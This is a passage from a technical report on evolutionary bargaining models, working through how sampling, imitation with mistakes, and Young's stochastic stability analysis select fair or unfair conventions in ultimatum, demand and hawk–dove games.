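The share of equal splits goes down, up and down again as the number of trials, k, increases. With an even number of trials, the high offer looks better even if only half of the low offers fail. With an odd number, a majority has to fail, such as two out of three or three out of five. This pattern has nothing to do with how much the agents know about their opponents, and it would smooth out in a model where agents differed in their number of trials. But any single prediction for "small samples" is unreliable, because changing k from 2 to 3 cuts the share of equal splits by more than half.

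If the sum a stays fixed while the number of trials k grows, the condition that a exceeds 2k eventually fails. With a sum of 10, for example, high offers can persist with two, three or four trials. In Lahkar and Mahanta's interpretation, the unfair equilibrium becomes globally stable once the condition fails.

### Imitation with mistakes

Gale and colleagues also obtain high offers, but in a model where agents follow the *replicator dynamic*. Under this dynamic, an option's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds its population's average, which can happen when dissatisfied agents copy others. When the sum is 40 and every strategy starts out equally common, the population settles on an offer of 9, or 22.5% of the sum. Low offers become rare before all responders have learned to accept them, and after that responders get almost no experience that would teach them to do so.

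The obvious objection is that a few stray low offers would keep the lesson going, so Gale and his co-authors add mistakes. A small fraction of each population misreads the game and picks a strategy at random. The result then depends on which side makes more mistakes:

| Proposers who misread the game | Responders who misread the game | Most common offer out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 9 |
| 1% | 1% | 7 |
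| 1% | 0.1% | 3 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 1 |

Proposers' mistakes produce low offers, from which responders learn to accept. Responders' mistakes keep some of them rejecting low offers, which makes those offers unprofitable. In the two-offer version, a high offer gives each side 2, and an accepted low offer gives the proposer 3 and the responder 1. Proposers prefer the high offer as long as more than a third of responders would reject the low one. When nearly all proposers offer half, responders gain almost nothing from being willing to accept low offers, so random mistakes pull them towards an even split between accepting and rejecting. High offers survive if responders are more than 3 + 2√2 (about 5.8) times as error-prone as proposers. Otherwise the population ends in the unfair equilibrium.

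Gale and his co-authors argue that responders should be more error-prone near the unfair equilibrium, because they have only 1 at stake and people are less attentive when little depends on their choice. They ran 16 calculations with error rates that rise as the stakes fall. In all of them, the most common offer was 9, and responders made two to four times as many mistakes as proposers.

In both models, high offers survive because some responders would refuse low ones, but these responders persist for different reasons. Under imitation, they persist because refusing low offers loses them almost nothing when nobody makes any, and in the end there are hardly any low offers and almost no failed deals. Under payoff sampling, low offers remain common, and between 15% and 27% of meetings fail in the states above. High offers survive under payoff sampling only if the low offer is a small fraction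 of the sum, whereas under imitation a small low offer makes it harder for them to survive because it tempts proposers more. When the noisy two-offer calculation is repeated for a sum of 10 and a low offer of 1, responders must be about 18 times as error-prone as proposers for high offers to survive, instead of 5.8 times.

The imitation result also depends on the kind of mistakes people make. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, argue that mistakes spread evenly over the whole range push offers and acceptance thresholds up, because they average half the sum while selection pushes behaviour towards the bottom of the range. Replacing these mistakes with small steps away from an agent's current strategy changed the results, and they conclude that this bias was the main cause of the high offers. Gale and his co-authors had warned against reading much into the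 figure of 20%, since mistakes concentrated near zero produce lower offers. Payoff sampling avoids this objection because its agents make no random mistakes and go wrong only by drawing inferences from unrepresentative trials.

Both two-offer models leave out every offer between the minimum and half. *Using Minigames to Explain Imperfect Outcomes in the Ultimatum Game* finds that, under imitation with mistakes, a two-offer game is a poor substitute for the full game unless the analysis ties it to a particular equilibrium of the full game. It also finds that equilibria with lower offers are easier to stabilise, partly because proposers have more to lose by offering even less. Restricting offers to half or almost nothing may therefore exaggerate how well the equal split survives.

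*Sampling Dynamics of a Symmetric Ultimatum Game* (Miękisz and Ramsza, 2013) includes an intermediate offer under a sampling rule. Agents can be either proposer or responder, and one of their three strategies is a social norm that changes with agents' beliefs about the average offer. The norm settles where the offer and the belief agree, at about 15% of the sum, and this state is globally stable. An intermediate option that adapts to experience can therefore end well above the minimum but still far below half.

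### The demand game in a single population

Unlike in the ultimatum game, the equal split is one of the strict equilibria in the demand game with demands of 2, 5 and 8, so payoff sampling can select between fair and unfair conventions. The working below is original to this report and shows each step so that readers can check it.

Start with a single population whose members try each demand once. Let l be the share who demand 2 and h the share who demand 8. A demand of 8 succeeds only against a 2, and a demand of 5 fails only against an 8. An agent therefore adopts 8 whenever her trial of 8 meets someone who demands 2, which has probability l. She adopts 2 if her trial of 8 fails and her trial of 5 meets someone who demands 8, which has probability (1 − l)h. In all other cases she adopts 5. This gives

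dh/dt = l − h

dl/dt = (1 − l)h − l.

The first equation adds l and subtracts h, while the second adds h − lh and subtracts l. Everything cancels except one term:

d(l + h)/dt = −lh.

The combined share of agents demanding 2 or 8 falls at a rate equal to the product of the two shares. If only one of these demands is in use, the other appears, because agents who demand 8 lead others to switch to 2, and agents who demand 2 lead others to try 8. The product is then positive, so the combined share keeps falling. From any starting state, all agents end up demanding 5, and no deals are then lost.

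This includes the mixture of one quarter 2s and three quarters 8s in which well-informed agents can get stuck. If an agent tries 5 once against a 2 and tries 8 once against an 8, then 5 looks best to her, although it earns the least on average in this mixture. This happens to 19% of revising agents, so the population escapes.

With a very large number of trials, the population would not escape this mixture. Almost nobody would adopt 5, because its average payoff would be well below 2. If slightly more than a quarter of agents demanded 2, nearly everyone's trials of 8 would average more than 2, and revising agents would choose 8. If slightly fewer did, revising agents would choose 2. About a quarter of agents would therefore keep demanding 2 and three quarters 8, and more than half of all deals would still fail. For a population that starts near this mixture, more evidence makes the outcome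 less fair and less efficient, because agents no longer make the lucky mistakes that would have led out of it.

### Buyers and sellers

Now let buyers meet only sellers. With one trial, the share of buyers who demand 8 moves towards the share of sellers who demand 2, and the share of sellers who demand 8 moves towards the share of buyers who demand 2. At a rest point these shares are equal. Write b for the share of buyers who demand 2 and s for the share of sellers who do. A buyer adopts 2 if her trial of 8 fails, which has probability 1 − s, and her trial of 5 meets a seller who demands 8, which has probability b at a rest point. So

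b = (1 − s)b, which means that bs = 0.

The condition for sellers gives the same result. At least one side must have nobody who demands 2, but the conditions don't determine how many people on the other side do.

If no buyer demands 2, then no seller demands 8, and there is a rest point for every s from 0 to 1 at which a share s of buyers demand 8, the same share of sellers demand 2, and everyone else demands 5. These rest points form a line from the equal split, where everyone demands 5, to the convention that favours buyers, where all buyers demand 8 and all sellers demand 2. A second line runs from the equal split to the convention that favours sellers.

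Halfway along a line, each of four outcomes occurs in a quarter of meetings. The sides split the sum equally, they divide it 8 to 2, they demand 5 and 2 and leave 3 unclaimed, or they demand 8 and 5 and the deal fails. If something shifts the population a little way along the line, it does not return, so none of these states is stable. Where the market ends up depends on where it started. If buyers and sellers start with identical shares, they reach the equal split, just as a single population does.

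A second or third trial replaces the line with definite conventions. Near any convention, the outcome depends on whether a single exception among an agent's trials can change her choice. The following table shows the totals for an agent who has met one such exception. Each cell gives the total for the demand that could attract her, followed by the total for her current demand.

| Exception met by the agent | 1 trial | 2 trials | 3 trials |
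|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal convention: seller's demand of 5 succeeds once | 5 against 2 | 5 against 4 | 5 against 6 |
| Unequal convention: buyer's demand of 8 fails once, 5 always succeeds | 5 against 0 | 10 against 8 | 15 against 16 |
| Equal convention: demand of 5 fails once, 2 always succeeds | 2 against 0 | 4 against 5 | 6 against 10 |
| Equal convention: demand of 8 succeeds once | 8 against 5 | 8 against 10 | 8 against 15 |

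With two trials, the unequal convention is unstable. A seller who meets one softer buyer while testing 5 switches to 5, and a buyer who meets one of these sellers while testing 8 also switches to 5. Agents on both sides have two chances to meet an exception, so deviants on one side create about twice as many on the other, as in the ultimatum minigame. The equal convention is stable because a single exception doesn't change anyone's choice.

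With three trials, one exception no longer changes either side's choice between 5 and the unequal demand, though the margin is only 1 in each case. A seller does switch to 8 if that demand succeeds once against a buyer who demands 2, because she then earns 8 from it and only 6 from demanding 2. But near this convention buyers almost never have a reason to adopt 2, so the few who demand it disappear, and the sellers who switched to 8 after meeting them disappear too. Both unequal conventions are therefore stable, and so is the equal one. The same comparisons hold for every larger number of trials k, since 8(k − 1) is greater than 5k and 2k is greater than 5 whenever k is at least 3.

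It is possible to work out how much of the market each convention attracts if buyers start with demands of 5 and 8 only and sellers with 2 and 5 only. Let h now be the share of buyers who demand 8 and s the share of sellers who demand 2. With two trials, a buyer adopts 8 only if both sellers she tries it on give way, and a seller adopts 2 only if both buyers she tries 5 on insist on 8:

dh/dt = s² − h

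ds/dt = h² − s.

With two trials, unless everyone is already at the unequal convention, the share of buyers demanding 8 (h) and the share of sellers conceding (s) both fall to zero, and the market reaches the equal split. With three trials, a buyer adopts 8 if two of the three demands for it succeed, since they earn 16 in total against 15 from demanding 5. A seller concedes if demanding 5 fails in two of three trials, since that earns 5 in total against 6 from conceding. The probabilities of these choices change from s² and h² to 3s² − 2s³ and 3h² − 2h³, and the line h + s = 1 separates starting points that lead to the equal split from those that lead to the unequal convention. If 60% of buyers demand 8 and 50% of sellers concede, the market ends with buyers taking 8 in every deal, whereas with two trials it would have ended in equal shares.

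More data therefore do not consistently make outcomes fairer or less fair. With four trials, a buyer needs at least three successes to prefer 8, because two bring only 16 against 20, and a seller gives way only after at least three failures. If h and s start out equal, both must exceed about 77% for the unequal convention to win, compared with 50% when agents make three trials. The equal split is therefore easier to reach with four trials than with three, but it is still not guaranteed from these starting points, whereas with two trials it is.

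The result also depends on the demands being 2, 5 and 8. If they are 3, 5 and 7, a seller who succeeds once in two trials of 5 earns 5, against 6 from demanding 3 twice, so she keeps conceding and the unequal convention is already stable with two trials. In general, two trials undermine an unequal convention only if the weaker side gets less than a quarter of the sum, because one success in demanding half must earn more than two of the weaker side's shares. Under payoff sampling, an 80–20 division is therefore easier to dislodge than a 70–30 one. The ultimatum minigame has the same threshold, with low offers giving way to a mixture only if a is above 4.

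## Replying to a few observed opponents

A bargainer can also learn by watching other people's deals. Under action sampling, she observes k members of the other side and plays the best reply to what they did, as if they were the whole population. Suppose a seller in the hawk–dove game with g = 0.85 has seen five buyers, four of whom insisted. Insisting against these five would have earned her 1.85, all of it from the one buyer who gave way. Giving way would have earned 1 from that buyer and 0.15 from each of the others, or 1.6 in total, so she insists. If all five had insisted, she would have given way.

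In general, if X of the k opponents insisted, insisting earns (1 + g)(k − X) against the sample and giving way earns k − gX. The first total is larger when

X/k < g.

An agent who treats her sample as the truth therefore insists if the share of insisters in it is below g. Only the share of insisters she expects affects the comparison, so, as Arigapudi and colleagues point out, any method of inference that sets this expectation equal to the sample average leads to the same choice.

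Because an action sampler knows the payoff table, she avoids some of a payoff sampler's mistakes. A strictly dominated option is never the best reply to a sample, so action samplers always defect in the prisoner's dilemma and never give away books. In the ultimatum minigame, a responder who knows the payoff table can see that accepting a low offer never earns less than rejecting it. If she accepts when the two would earn the same, she always plans to accept, and proposers learn to make the low offer instead of the high one.

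Action samplers can still be wrong about how common each kind of opponent is. This matters in the hawk–dove game, where the best action depends on what the opponent does.

### One sample size for everyone

The standard result is that if the better-paying action always becomes more common, one side of the market ends up insisting and the other giving way. Arigapudi and colleagues doubt that this describes house sales, where the two sides often share the gains fairly equally and talks often fail. In a 2022 working paper, they asked whether sampling could explain the difference. Its successor, *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination* (Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber, 2025, *American Economic Journal: Microeconomics*), extends the results on action sampling to every two-player, two-action game with two strict equilibria.

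Arigapudi and colleagues prove that if all agents observe the same number of opponents, and that number is at least two, almost every starting point leads to one of the unequal conventions. Small samples alone therefore do not overturn the standard prediction. If everyone observes a single opponent, however, each agent does the opposite of what she saw. The share of buyers who insist then moves towards the share of sellers who give way, and there is a line of rest points, none of them stable, much as in the demand game with one trial.

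Suppose that everyone observes three opponents and g is 0.85. An agent insists unless all three opponents insisted, so if a share p of the other side insists, a share 1 − p³ of revising agents will insist. The two sides balance when 68% of each insist, and 47% of deals then fail. But if the share of insisting buyers rises by one percentage point, the share of revising sellers who insist falls by about 1.4 points. Buyers react just as strongly to changes among sellers, and the gap grows until one side always gets its way.

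The same thing happens at other sample sizes. As the share of insisters on one side rises from 0 to 100%, the inflow on the other side falls from 100% to 0, so on average it falls one percentage point for each point the share rises. With a single sample size, most of the fall happens in one steep stretch. The balanced state always lies where the inflow falls faster than the share rises.

### When both conventions break down

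In the next example, 60% of the agents on each side observe one opponent and 40% observe five, and g is still 0.85. Play starts near the convention in which buyers insist and sellers give way, but a small share b of buyers give way and a small share s of sellers insist.

Nearly all sellers see only insisting buyers, and give way. If a seller sees one buyer who gave way, she insists, even if she saw five buyers, because the share who insisted, 4/5, is below 0.85. The chance of seeing such a buyer is about b with one observation and 5b with five, so the inflow of insisting sellers is about (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5)b, or 2.6b.

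Buyers are harder to move. A buyer who has seen one insisting seller among five still insists, because 1/5 is far below 0.85. Only a buyer whose single observation was an insisting seller gives way, so the inflow of such buyers is 0.6s. Together,

ds/dt = 2.6b − s

db/dt = 0.6s − b.

Each buyer who gives way leads to 2.6 insisting sellers, who in turn lead to 2.6 × 0.6 = 1.56 buyers who give way. Because 1.56 is more than 1, the deviations grow. While they remain rare, they increase about twelvefold for every ten revisions per agent.

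The general condition for leaving a convention is

share of agents with one observation on one side × mean sample size on the other side > 1.

The first factor refers to the side that insists and the second to the side that gives way when g is above one half, and the reverse when g is below one half. Leaving the opposite convention requires the same inequality with buyers and sellers swapped. Arigapudi and colleagues show that if both inequalities hold, the market reaches a mixed state from every starting point except the two conventions.

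The mean in this condition counts only agents whose reply can be changed by one rare observation. Insisting gains g against an opponent who gives way, and giving way gains 1 − g against one who insists. For an agent that has seen five opponents, the one exception outweighs the other four only if one of these gains is more than four times the other, which requires g to be above 0.8 or below 0.2. Above 0.8, an insister takes more than 1.8 of the 2 available, over nine times what the other party gets. Below 0.2, the shares are much closer, at most 1.2 against 0.8, but insisting gains so little that one insisting opponent in five makes an agent give way.

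Larger samples can therefore make the conventions unstable and then stable again. If the better-informed 40% saw only two opponents, the product would be 0.6 × 1.4 = 0.84, and both conventions would be stable. With five observations, the product is 1.56 and both are unstable. With seven, one exception no longer changes these agents' reply, because 6/7 is above 0.85. They drop out of the mean, the product falls to 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and both conventions are stable again. The result is less sensitive to the proportions of the two groups. With samples of one and five, both conventions are unstable whenever the share of one-observation agents is above 25% and below 100%.

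Solving for the rest point gives these outcomes for the 60–40 mixture:

| | g = 0.15 | g = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents who insist, on each side | 40% | 60% |
| Deals lost | 16% | 37% |
| Deals closed on unequal terms | 48% | 48% |
| Equal splits | 37% | 16% |
| Average payoff on each side | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Payoffs under an unequal convention | 1.15 and 0.85 | 1.85 and 0.15 |

Buyers and sellers do equally well on average in the mixed state, although almost half of all meetings end in an unequal deal. When g is 0.85, the weaker side again does better with frequent breakdown than under a convention that favours the other side. When g is 0.15, even the weaker side would do slightly better under the convention, unlike in the mixed equilibrium of well-informed agents.

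The two sides may also differ in how many opponents they observe. Suppose that buyers are still a 60–40 mixture but every seller observes five buyers. With g at 0.85, the convention in which buyers insist is unstable, since 0.6 × 5 = 3. The convention in which sellers insist is stable, because no seller relies on a single observation, so the market moves to it. With g at 0.15, the same reasoning leads to a market in which sellers give way. Better information therefore gives sellers the larger share when g is 0.85 and the smaller share when g is 0.15. In both cases they end up taking the safer action, the one with the higher expected payoff against an opponent equally likely to insist or give way.

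In the hawk–dove game, both conventions can fail only because the safer action is the same for both sides, while each convention requires the sides to act differently. The demand game with demands of 2, 5 and 8 lacks this conflict. Near the equal split, one unusual opponent changes an agent's reply only if she has observed no others. The equal split is therefore stable as long as some agents on either side observe at least two opponents. The 8-against-2 convention is unstable if everyone observes two opponents and stable if everyone observes three, as it is under payoff sampling.

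### How well-informed agents steady a mixed state

A mixed state can be stable alongside stable conventions, even when every agent observes more than one opponent. In an example from the 2022 paper, g is 0.95, 30% of agents on each side observe two opponents, and 70% observe fifty. About 88% of starting points lead to a state in which the two sides behave alike. Solving for that state shows that about 80% of each side insist and 65% of deals fail.

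Insisting is the best reply as long as fewer than 95% of opponents insist. When the true share is 80%, agents who observe fifty opponents nearly always judge this correctly, so almost all of them insist. They still do if the share rises to 82% or falls to 78%. Only the minority who observe two opponents react noticeably. A one-point rise in insistence on one side therefore lowers the inflow of insisting agents on the other by only about half a point, and the disturbance dies out. If everyone observed two opponents, the inflow would fall by 1.2 points and the disturbance would grow.

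Although buyers and sellers are treated equally, payoffs differ within each side. Agents who observe two opponents give way whenever both insisted, which happens about 65% of the time. They earn 0.29 on average, compared with 0.38 for well-informed agents. Arigapudi and colleagues suggest that such agents might persist because first-time traders keep entering the market and because people tend to overestimate how well a small sample represents a population. They suggest housing and used-car markets as examples of novices trading with professionals.

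The 2025 paper proves that mixed states of this kind can have a miscoordination rate above 50%. In the hawk–dove game, miscoordination includes cases where both parties give way and split equally, so a high rate does not necessarily mean that many deals fail. In one of the paper's examples, half of the agents observe three opponents, half observe a thousand, and 65% of pairs miscoordinate. If the example represents a hawk–dove game with g of about 0.05, 5% of deals fail and 59% are equal splits. With g of about 0.95, 59% fail and 5% are equal splits.

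### Learning from payoffs instead

Payoff sampling can undermine both conventions even when everyone has the same sample size. Suppose everyone tries each action twice, g is 0.85, and the population is near the convention in which buyers insist. A buyer who meets one insisting seller in her two trials of insisting earns 1.85 in total. If both sellers give way in her two trials of giving way, she earns 2, so she switches to giving way. A seller who meets one buyer who gives way in her two trials of insisting also earns 1.85, compared with 0.3 from giving way to two insisting buyers, so she switches to insisting. As in the demand game with two trials, deviants on one side then create about twice as many on the other.

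A buyer who used action sampling and saw one seller insist and another give way would keep insisting, because she would judge both of her actions against the same two sellers rather than compare a bad draw for one action with a good draw for the other.

With two trials and any g above one half, the market settles where 58% of each side insist and a third of deals fail. With three trials and g at 0.85, one failure no longer stops a buyer from insisting, since she still earns 3.7 by insisting and 3 otherwise. Both conventions and the mixed state are then stable, so the outcome depends on where the market starts.

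The 2022 paper compares the two rules across 360 combinations of g and sample sizes. Under action sampling, 90% of the combinations lead to the unequal conventions and 10% to the mixed state that treats both sides alike. Under payoff sampling, about 50% lead to the conventions and 40% to that mixed state, while the rest have other mixed states or outcomes that depend on the starting state. These percentages depend on which combinations the researchers chose, so they do not estimate how often real markets break down, but they show that stable breakdown arises much more easily when agents compare payoffs. *Stable mixing in Hawk–Dove Games under best experienced payoff dynamics* (Arigapudi and Heller, 2025) develops the payoff-sampling case separately and also finds that a few trials often lead to mixed states.

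### Adding noise to the reply

Agents in these models always play the best reply to their sample. Under *logit choice*, a common model of noisy decisions, an agent usually picks the action that looks better, but picks the other more often when the payoffs are closer. Arigapudi and colleagues studied logit choice in agents who know the whole population state. When everyone was equally noisy, a substantial mixture was stable in their examples only if 27% of revising agents would choose wrongly even against a unanimous population. When 55% were moderately noisy and 45% almost exact, 8% was enough. Differences in accuracy therefore seem to matter more than the source of error.

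*Sampling Logit Equilibrium and Endogenous Payoff Distortion* (Osawa, 2026) combines logit choice with action sampling in a single population where everyone has the same sample size. When each agent observes one opponent, any amount of noise leaves exactly one rest point, which the population reaches from every starting state. The argument also applies to buyers and sellers in the hawk–dove game. Noise makes an agent's reply depend only partly on the one opponent she saw, so a one-point change on one side changes the inflow on the other by less than a point. A single stable state replaces the line of rest points. When the noise is small, about half of each side insist in that state and a quarter of deals fail.

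A very small amount of noise would also leave the mixed states of unequally informed agents in place, because it barely changes how strongly each side reacts to the other. Osawa leaves open whether the results of Arigapudi and colleagues hold with more noise.

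## Limited memory, occasional mistakes and the conventions that last

When every agent observes three or more opponents, the demand game with demands of 2, 5 and 8 has three stable conventions, and the starting state determines which one the market reaches. But people sometimes make mistakes or try an unusual demand, and if enough of them do so at about the same time, the market can move to another convention. In *An evolutionary model of bargaining* (1993), the economist Peyton Young worked out which convention such a market is in most of the time.

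### A record, a sample and a mistake

In each round of Young's model, one buyer and one seller play the demand game. They can consult a record of the last m bargains, and the round goes as follows:

1. The buyer looks at a random sample of k sellers' demands from the record, and the seller looks at a random sample of k buyers' demands.
2. Each makes the demand that would have earned the most against the sample. If several demands tie, the player may choose any of them.
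3. With a small probability ε, a player makes a random demand instead.
4. The new bargain enters the record and the oldest one drops out.

The first two steps apply action sampling to past demands. But random variation no longer averages out, because only one pair bargains at a time and the record is short.

Suppose the record holds 100 bargains and each sample holds 20. Without mistakes, the market always ends up at a convention. Twenty sellers in a row might draw samples that lead them all to demand, say, 5. The next 20 buyers might then draw exactly those 20 demands and reply with 5, while the sellers keep demanding 5 because they still draw the old samples. After that, sellers can draw the buyers' 5s, and the record can fill up with equal splits. Such a run of luck is very unlikely at any given moment, but it happens eventually. Once the record holds only one division, every sample looks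 the same and nobody has a reason to change. *Perseverance, Information and Stochastically Stable Outcomes* (Agastya, 1994) restates the theorem, which requires samples to cover less than half of the record.

With mistakes, no convention lasts forever. The market stays at one convention for a long time, then moves fairly quickly to another, where it again stays for a long time. A convention is *stochastically stable* if the share of time the market spends at it does not fall to zero as ε approaches zero.

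The test is to count the mistakes a change requires. If ε is the probability of a mistake, the chance of a change that requires j mistakes is roughly proportional to ε to the power j. When ε is 0.001, a change that requires eight mistakes is therefore about a billion times rarer than one that requires five. Lucky samples aren't counted, because their probability stays the same as mistakes become rarer.

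### Counting mistakes in the 2-5-8 game

Suppose that buyers conventionally demand 8 and sellers demand 2. Five buyers then demand 2 by mistake, and the next seller's sample of 20 includes all five. Against this sample, demanding 8 would have earned her 8 × 5 = 40, the same as demanding 2 every time (2 × 20), so she may demand 8. If enough sellers do this, buyers start to see samples full of 8s and demand 2 in response, so five mistakes can reverse the convention.

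The table gives the number of mistakes at which each change becomes possible with samples of 20:

| Current convention | Mistaken demands | Totals for the side that responds | Mistakes needed | New convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers 8, sellers 2 | Buyers demand 2 | Sellers: 40 from 8, 40 from 2 | 5 | Buyers 2, sellers 8 |
| Buyers 8, sellers 2 | Buyers demand 5 | Sellers: 40 from 5, 40 from 2 | 8 | Equal split |
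| Buyers 8, sellers 2 | Sellers demand 5 | Buyers: 100 from 5, 96 from 8 | 8 | Equal split |
| Buyers 8, sellers 2 | Sellers demand 8 | Buyers: 40 from 2, 40 from 8 | 15 | Buyers 2, sellers 8 |
| Equal split | Sellers demand 8 | Buyers: 40 from 2, 40 from 5 | 12 | Buyers 2, sellers 8 |
| Equal split | Sellers demand 2 | Buyers: 104 from 8, 100 from 5 | 13 | Buyers 8, sellers 2 |

The same numbers apply with buyers and sellers swapped. Reversing an unequal convention therefore takes 5 mistakes, moving from an unequal convention to the equal split takes 8, and leaving the equal split takes 12.

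To compare conventions, theorists draw *trees*. A tree for a given convention has one arrow leaving each other convention, and following the arrows from any of them leads to the given one. Theorists add up the mistakes needed to follow every arrow in a tree, and the conventions whose trees have the lowest totals are stochastically stable.

The direct tree for the equal split has two arrows of weight 8, for a total of 16. A tree that goes from one unequal convention to the other (5) and then to the equal split (8) has a total of only 13. Any tree for an unequal convention must include an arrow out of the equal split (12) and an arrow out of the other unequal convention (at least 5), so its total is at least 17. The equal split is therefore the only stochastically stable convention.

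Combining different mistakes does not reduce the number needed to reach the equal split. After five mistakes have started to reverse an unequal convention, the record holds a mixture of 2s and 8s. Demanding 5 is then a best reply only if it earns at least 40, which is what demanding 2 earns, and at least as much as demanding 8. If the sample includes t demands of 2 and f demands of 5, then 5(t + f) must be at least 40 and at least 8t. Both conditions hold only if f is 3 or more. These three 5s are mistakes on top of the five that started the reversal, so this route also takes eight mistakes.

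Rounding can change the result when samples are small. With samples of three, one mistake can reverse an unequal convention, and two can move the agents from an unequal convention to the equal split or back. The tree with the fewest mistakes therefore has a total of 3 for every convention, so all three are stochastically stable. With samples of four, the minimum is 3 for the equal split and 4 for each unequal convention, so only the equal split is again stochastically stable.

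### Larger samples as bargaining power

Young's own result is for demands that can vary in small steps. The mistake that most easily upsets a convention is then asking for slightly too much. Suppose that players divide 10 in steps of 0.1 and that samples hold 1,000 demands. If the convention gives buyers 8, a buyer does better to ask for 7.9 once 13 sellers in her sample have demanded 2.1, because 7.9 × 1,000 is more than 8 × 987. A seller who gets 2 holds out until 50 buyers in her sample have demanded 8.1, because 0.1 is a much larger part of her share. Unequal conventions therefore tend to move towards equality. At the equal split, each side holds out until its sample contains 20 such mistakes.

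In general, a player with share x and sample size k gives up a small step d after about

k × d × u′(x) / u(x)

mistakes, where u is her utility and u′ is the rate at which it rises with money. A convention is only as durable as its weaker side, so the hardest one to leave is where the two sides' numbers are equal. The product of the two utilities, each raised to the power of that side's sample size, is largest at the same point.

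*A prospect theory Nash bargaining solution and its stochastic stability* (Sawa, 2021) summarises Young's theorem. When both sides have the same sample size, the lasting division is close to the Nash bargaining solution, and it is an equal split if their preferences are also alike. When the sample sizes differ, they act as weights in that solution. If buyers observe 1,000 demands and sellers observe 500, sellers give way at the equal split after 10 mistakes and buyers after 20. When buyers get two thirds of the sum, both sides give way after 15.

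Larger samples give a side more bargaining power because a few unusual demands are less likely to change its reply. If the members of a side differ in sample size, those with the smallest samples determine the whole side's bargaining power, because they change their demands first and may, by chance, be the ones who bargain for many rounds in a row.

The advantage disappears if people sometimes buy and sometimes sell, because both sides then contain the same kinds of agents, including the most easily swayed. The two numbers are then equal only at an equal split, even if people differ in their sample sizes and attitudes to risk.

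The theorem also holds in some extensions of the model. In *Clever Agents in Young's Evolutionary Bargaining Model*, Sáez-Martí and Weibull (1999) found that the Nash solution still holds when agents anticipate others' replies, as long as everyone is equally informed. Other changes to the model alter the lasting division. Sawa's players can take an outside option instead of bargaining, and they experience a failed bargain as the loss of that option. A player whose option is only slightly better than her opponent's can then get less than half of the sum, because she concedes for fear of this loss. She gets more than half only when her option is above a certain threshold.

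Agastya changed Young's model, in which money that nobody claims is lost, so that each side picks up a fixed fraction of it on top of what it demanded. In this version, mistaken demands are at most one step away from a best reply. If buyers pick up 80% of any remainder and sellers 20%, buyers still get only 2 of the 10 in the long run.

Buyers lose very little by asking for less. A buyer who lowers her demand by 0.1 while the seller's stays the same gets 0.08 of that back from the unclaimed remainder. With samples of 1,000, a buyer at the equal split gives way after 5 mistakes, and a seller after 17. If sample sizes are equal, each side's weight in the Nash solution is the fraction of the remainder that it does *not* receive.

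### How people go wrong

The theorem treats all mistakes as equally likely, even when a buyer who gets 8 suddenly asks for 2. Naidu, Hwang and Bowles (2010) consider this implausible in *Evolutionary bargaining with intentional idiosyncratic play*. They assume that people depart from a best reply on purpose, hoping to get more. For example, a group of workers might refuse a contract that gives most of the gain to the employer, but would not ask for a worse one.

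In the 2-5-8 game with samples of 20, this assumption rules out the five-mistake reversal, because that reversal requires the favoured side to ask for too little. The tree with the fewest mistakes then has 16 for the equal split and 20 for an unequal convention, so the equal split still lasts. Naidu and colleagues show that intentional and random mistakes also select the same division in the demand game with small steps.

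The type of mistake matters more in the *contract game*, where both players must name the same division to get anything. Asking for too little then makes the deal fail, just as asking for too much does. In one of that paper's examples, the row and column players can agree on payoffs of 5 and 60, 12 and 20, or 36 and 1. The first pair has the largest product and is the Nash solution. The middle pair gives both players the same fraction (a third) of the most they could get, which makes it the *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution*. Random mistakes select the middle pair, while intentional mistakes select the first. With intentional mistakes, the margin is small. The tree with the fewest mistakes requires 1.46 times as many mistakes as a group has members for the first pair, and 1.50 times as many for the middle pair.

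Hwang, Lim and colleagues, in *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice*, add a further possibility, which is that people make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones (logit choice). This gives four combinations, each of which selects a different solution in the contract game. If both sides value money in the same way, all four solutions divide it equally. They differ if, for example, the buyer's utility equals her money and the seller's is the square root of hers. The table shows how much of a sum of 10 the seller then gets:

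| | Mistakes in either direction | Only demands for more |
|---|---|---|
| All mistakes equally likely | Kalai–Smorodinsky: 3.8 | Nash: 3.3 |
| Costly mistakes are rarer | Logit bargaining solution: 4.4 | Egalitarian: 7.3 |

When every mistake is equally likely, the most disruptive one is for the other side to ask for almost nothing. A player who sees enough of these mistakes will claim nearly everything, and a few are enough if her current payoff is small compared with the most she could get. The hardest convention to leave therefore gives each side the same fraction of its maximum payoff.

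If people only ask for more, the most disruptive demand is one step above the current share. In the contract game, a player gives way only when about half of the other side makes this demand, because she can match either the old division or the new one but not both. If mistakes are equally likely, small differences in this fraction around one half decide the outcome, and they favour the Nash solution.

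If costly mistakes are also rarer, these small differences no longer matter, and a convention's durability depends on how willing people are to risk the payoff they have. Those who get the least have the least to lose, so they challenge the convention most often. The most durable convention therefore makes the worse-off side's payoff as high as possible, which means equal payoffs. This result depends on the scale of the utilities, which determines how often each side makes mistakes. If the seller's utility is twice the square root of her money, she gets 5.4 instead of 7.3. Changing the scale does not affect the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions.

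The *logit bargaining solution*, new in that paper, combines the two effects. Oddly, raising the most a player could get can leave her with less, because it makes her easier to tempt away from the conventions that treat her well.

In the demand game, by contrast, three of the four combinations select the Nash solution. According to Hwang and colleagues, only mistakes that are both intentional and payoff-sensitive lead to a different division, which is more equal.

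To see what mistakes people make, Hwang and colleagues had 100 students play a contract game with five options. In each session, two groups of ten played for 200 rounds. Players knew their own payoffs and how many members of the other group had chosen each option in the previous round, but not what the other group earned. More than 90% of choices were best replies, and every session reached a convention. The other 1,012 choices were mostly (83%) attempts to get more.

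That percentage overstates the evidence for intention, since players with low payoffs had few ways to ask for less. Random choices would have produced about 62%, based on the experiment's own breakdown. The gap is still large, and players also departed from best replies more often when those replies paid little. These findings support the combination that leads to equal payoffs. But the sessions were too short to test the long-run prediction. Three of the five settled on the Nash solution and only one on the egalitarian solution. In three pilot sessions where players could see each other's payoffs, all the groups settled on the egalitarian solution within a few rounds, probably because they already held a norm of equality.

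### Group labels and group size

In *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000) simulated a version of Young's model without buyers and sellers. Any two agents may meet, and each demands 30%, 50% or 70% of a sum. Each agent remembers her own last m opponents instead of consulting a public record, so two agents can have quite different beliefs about the same society.

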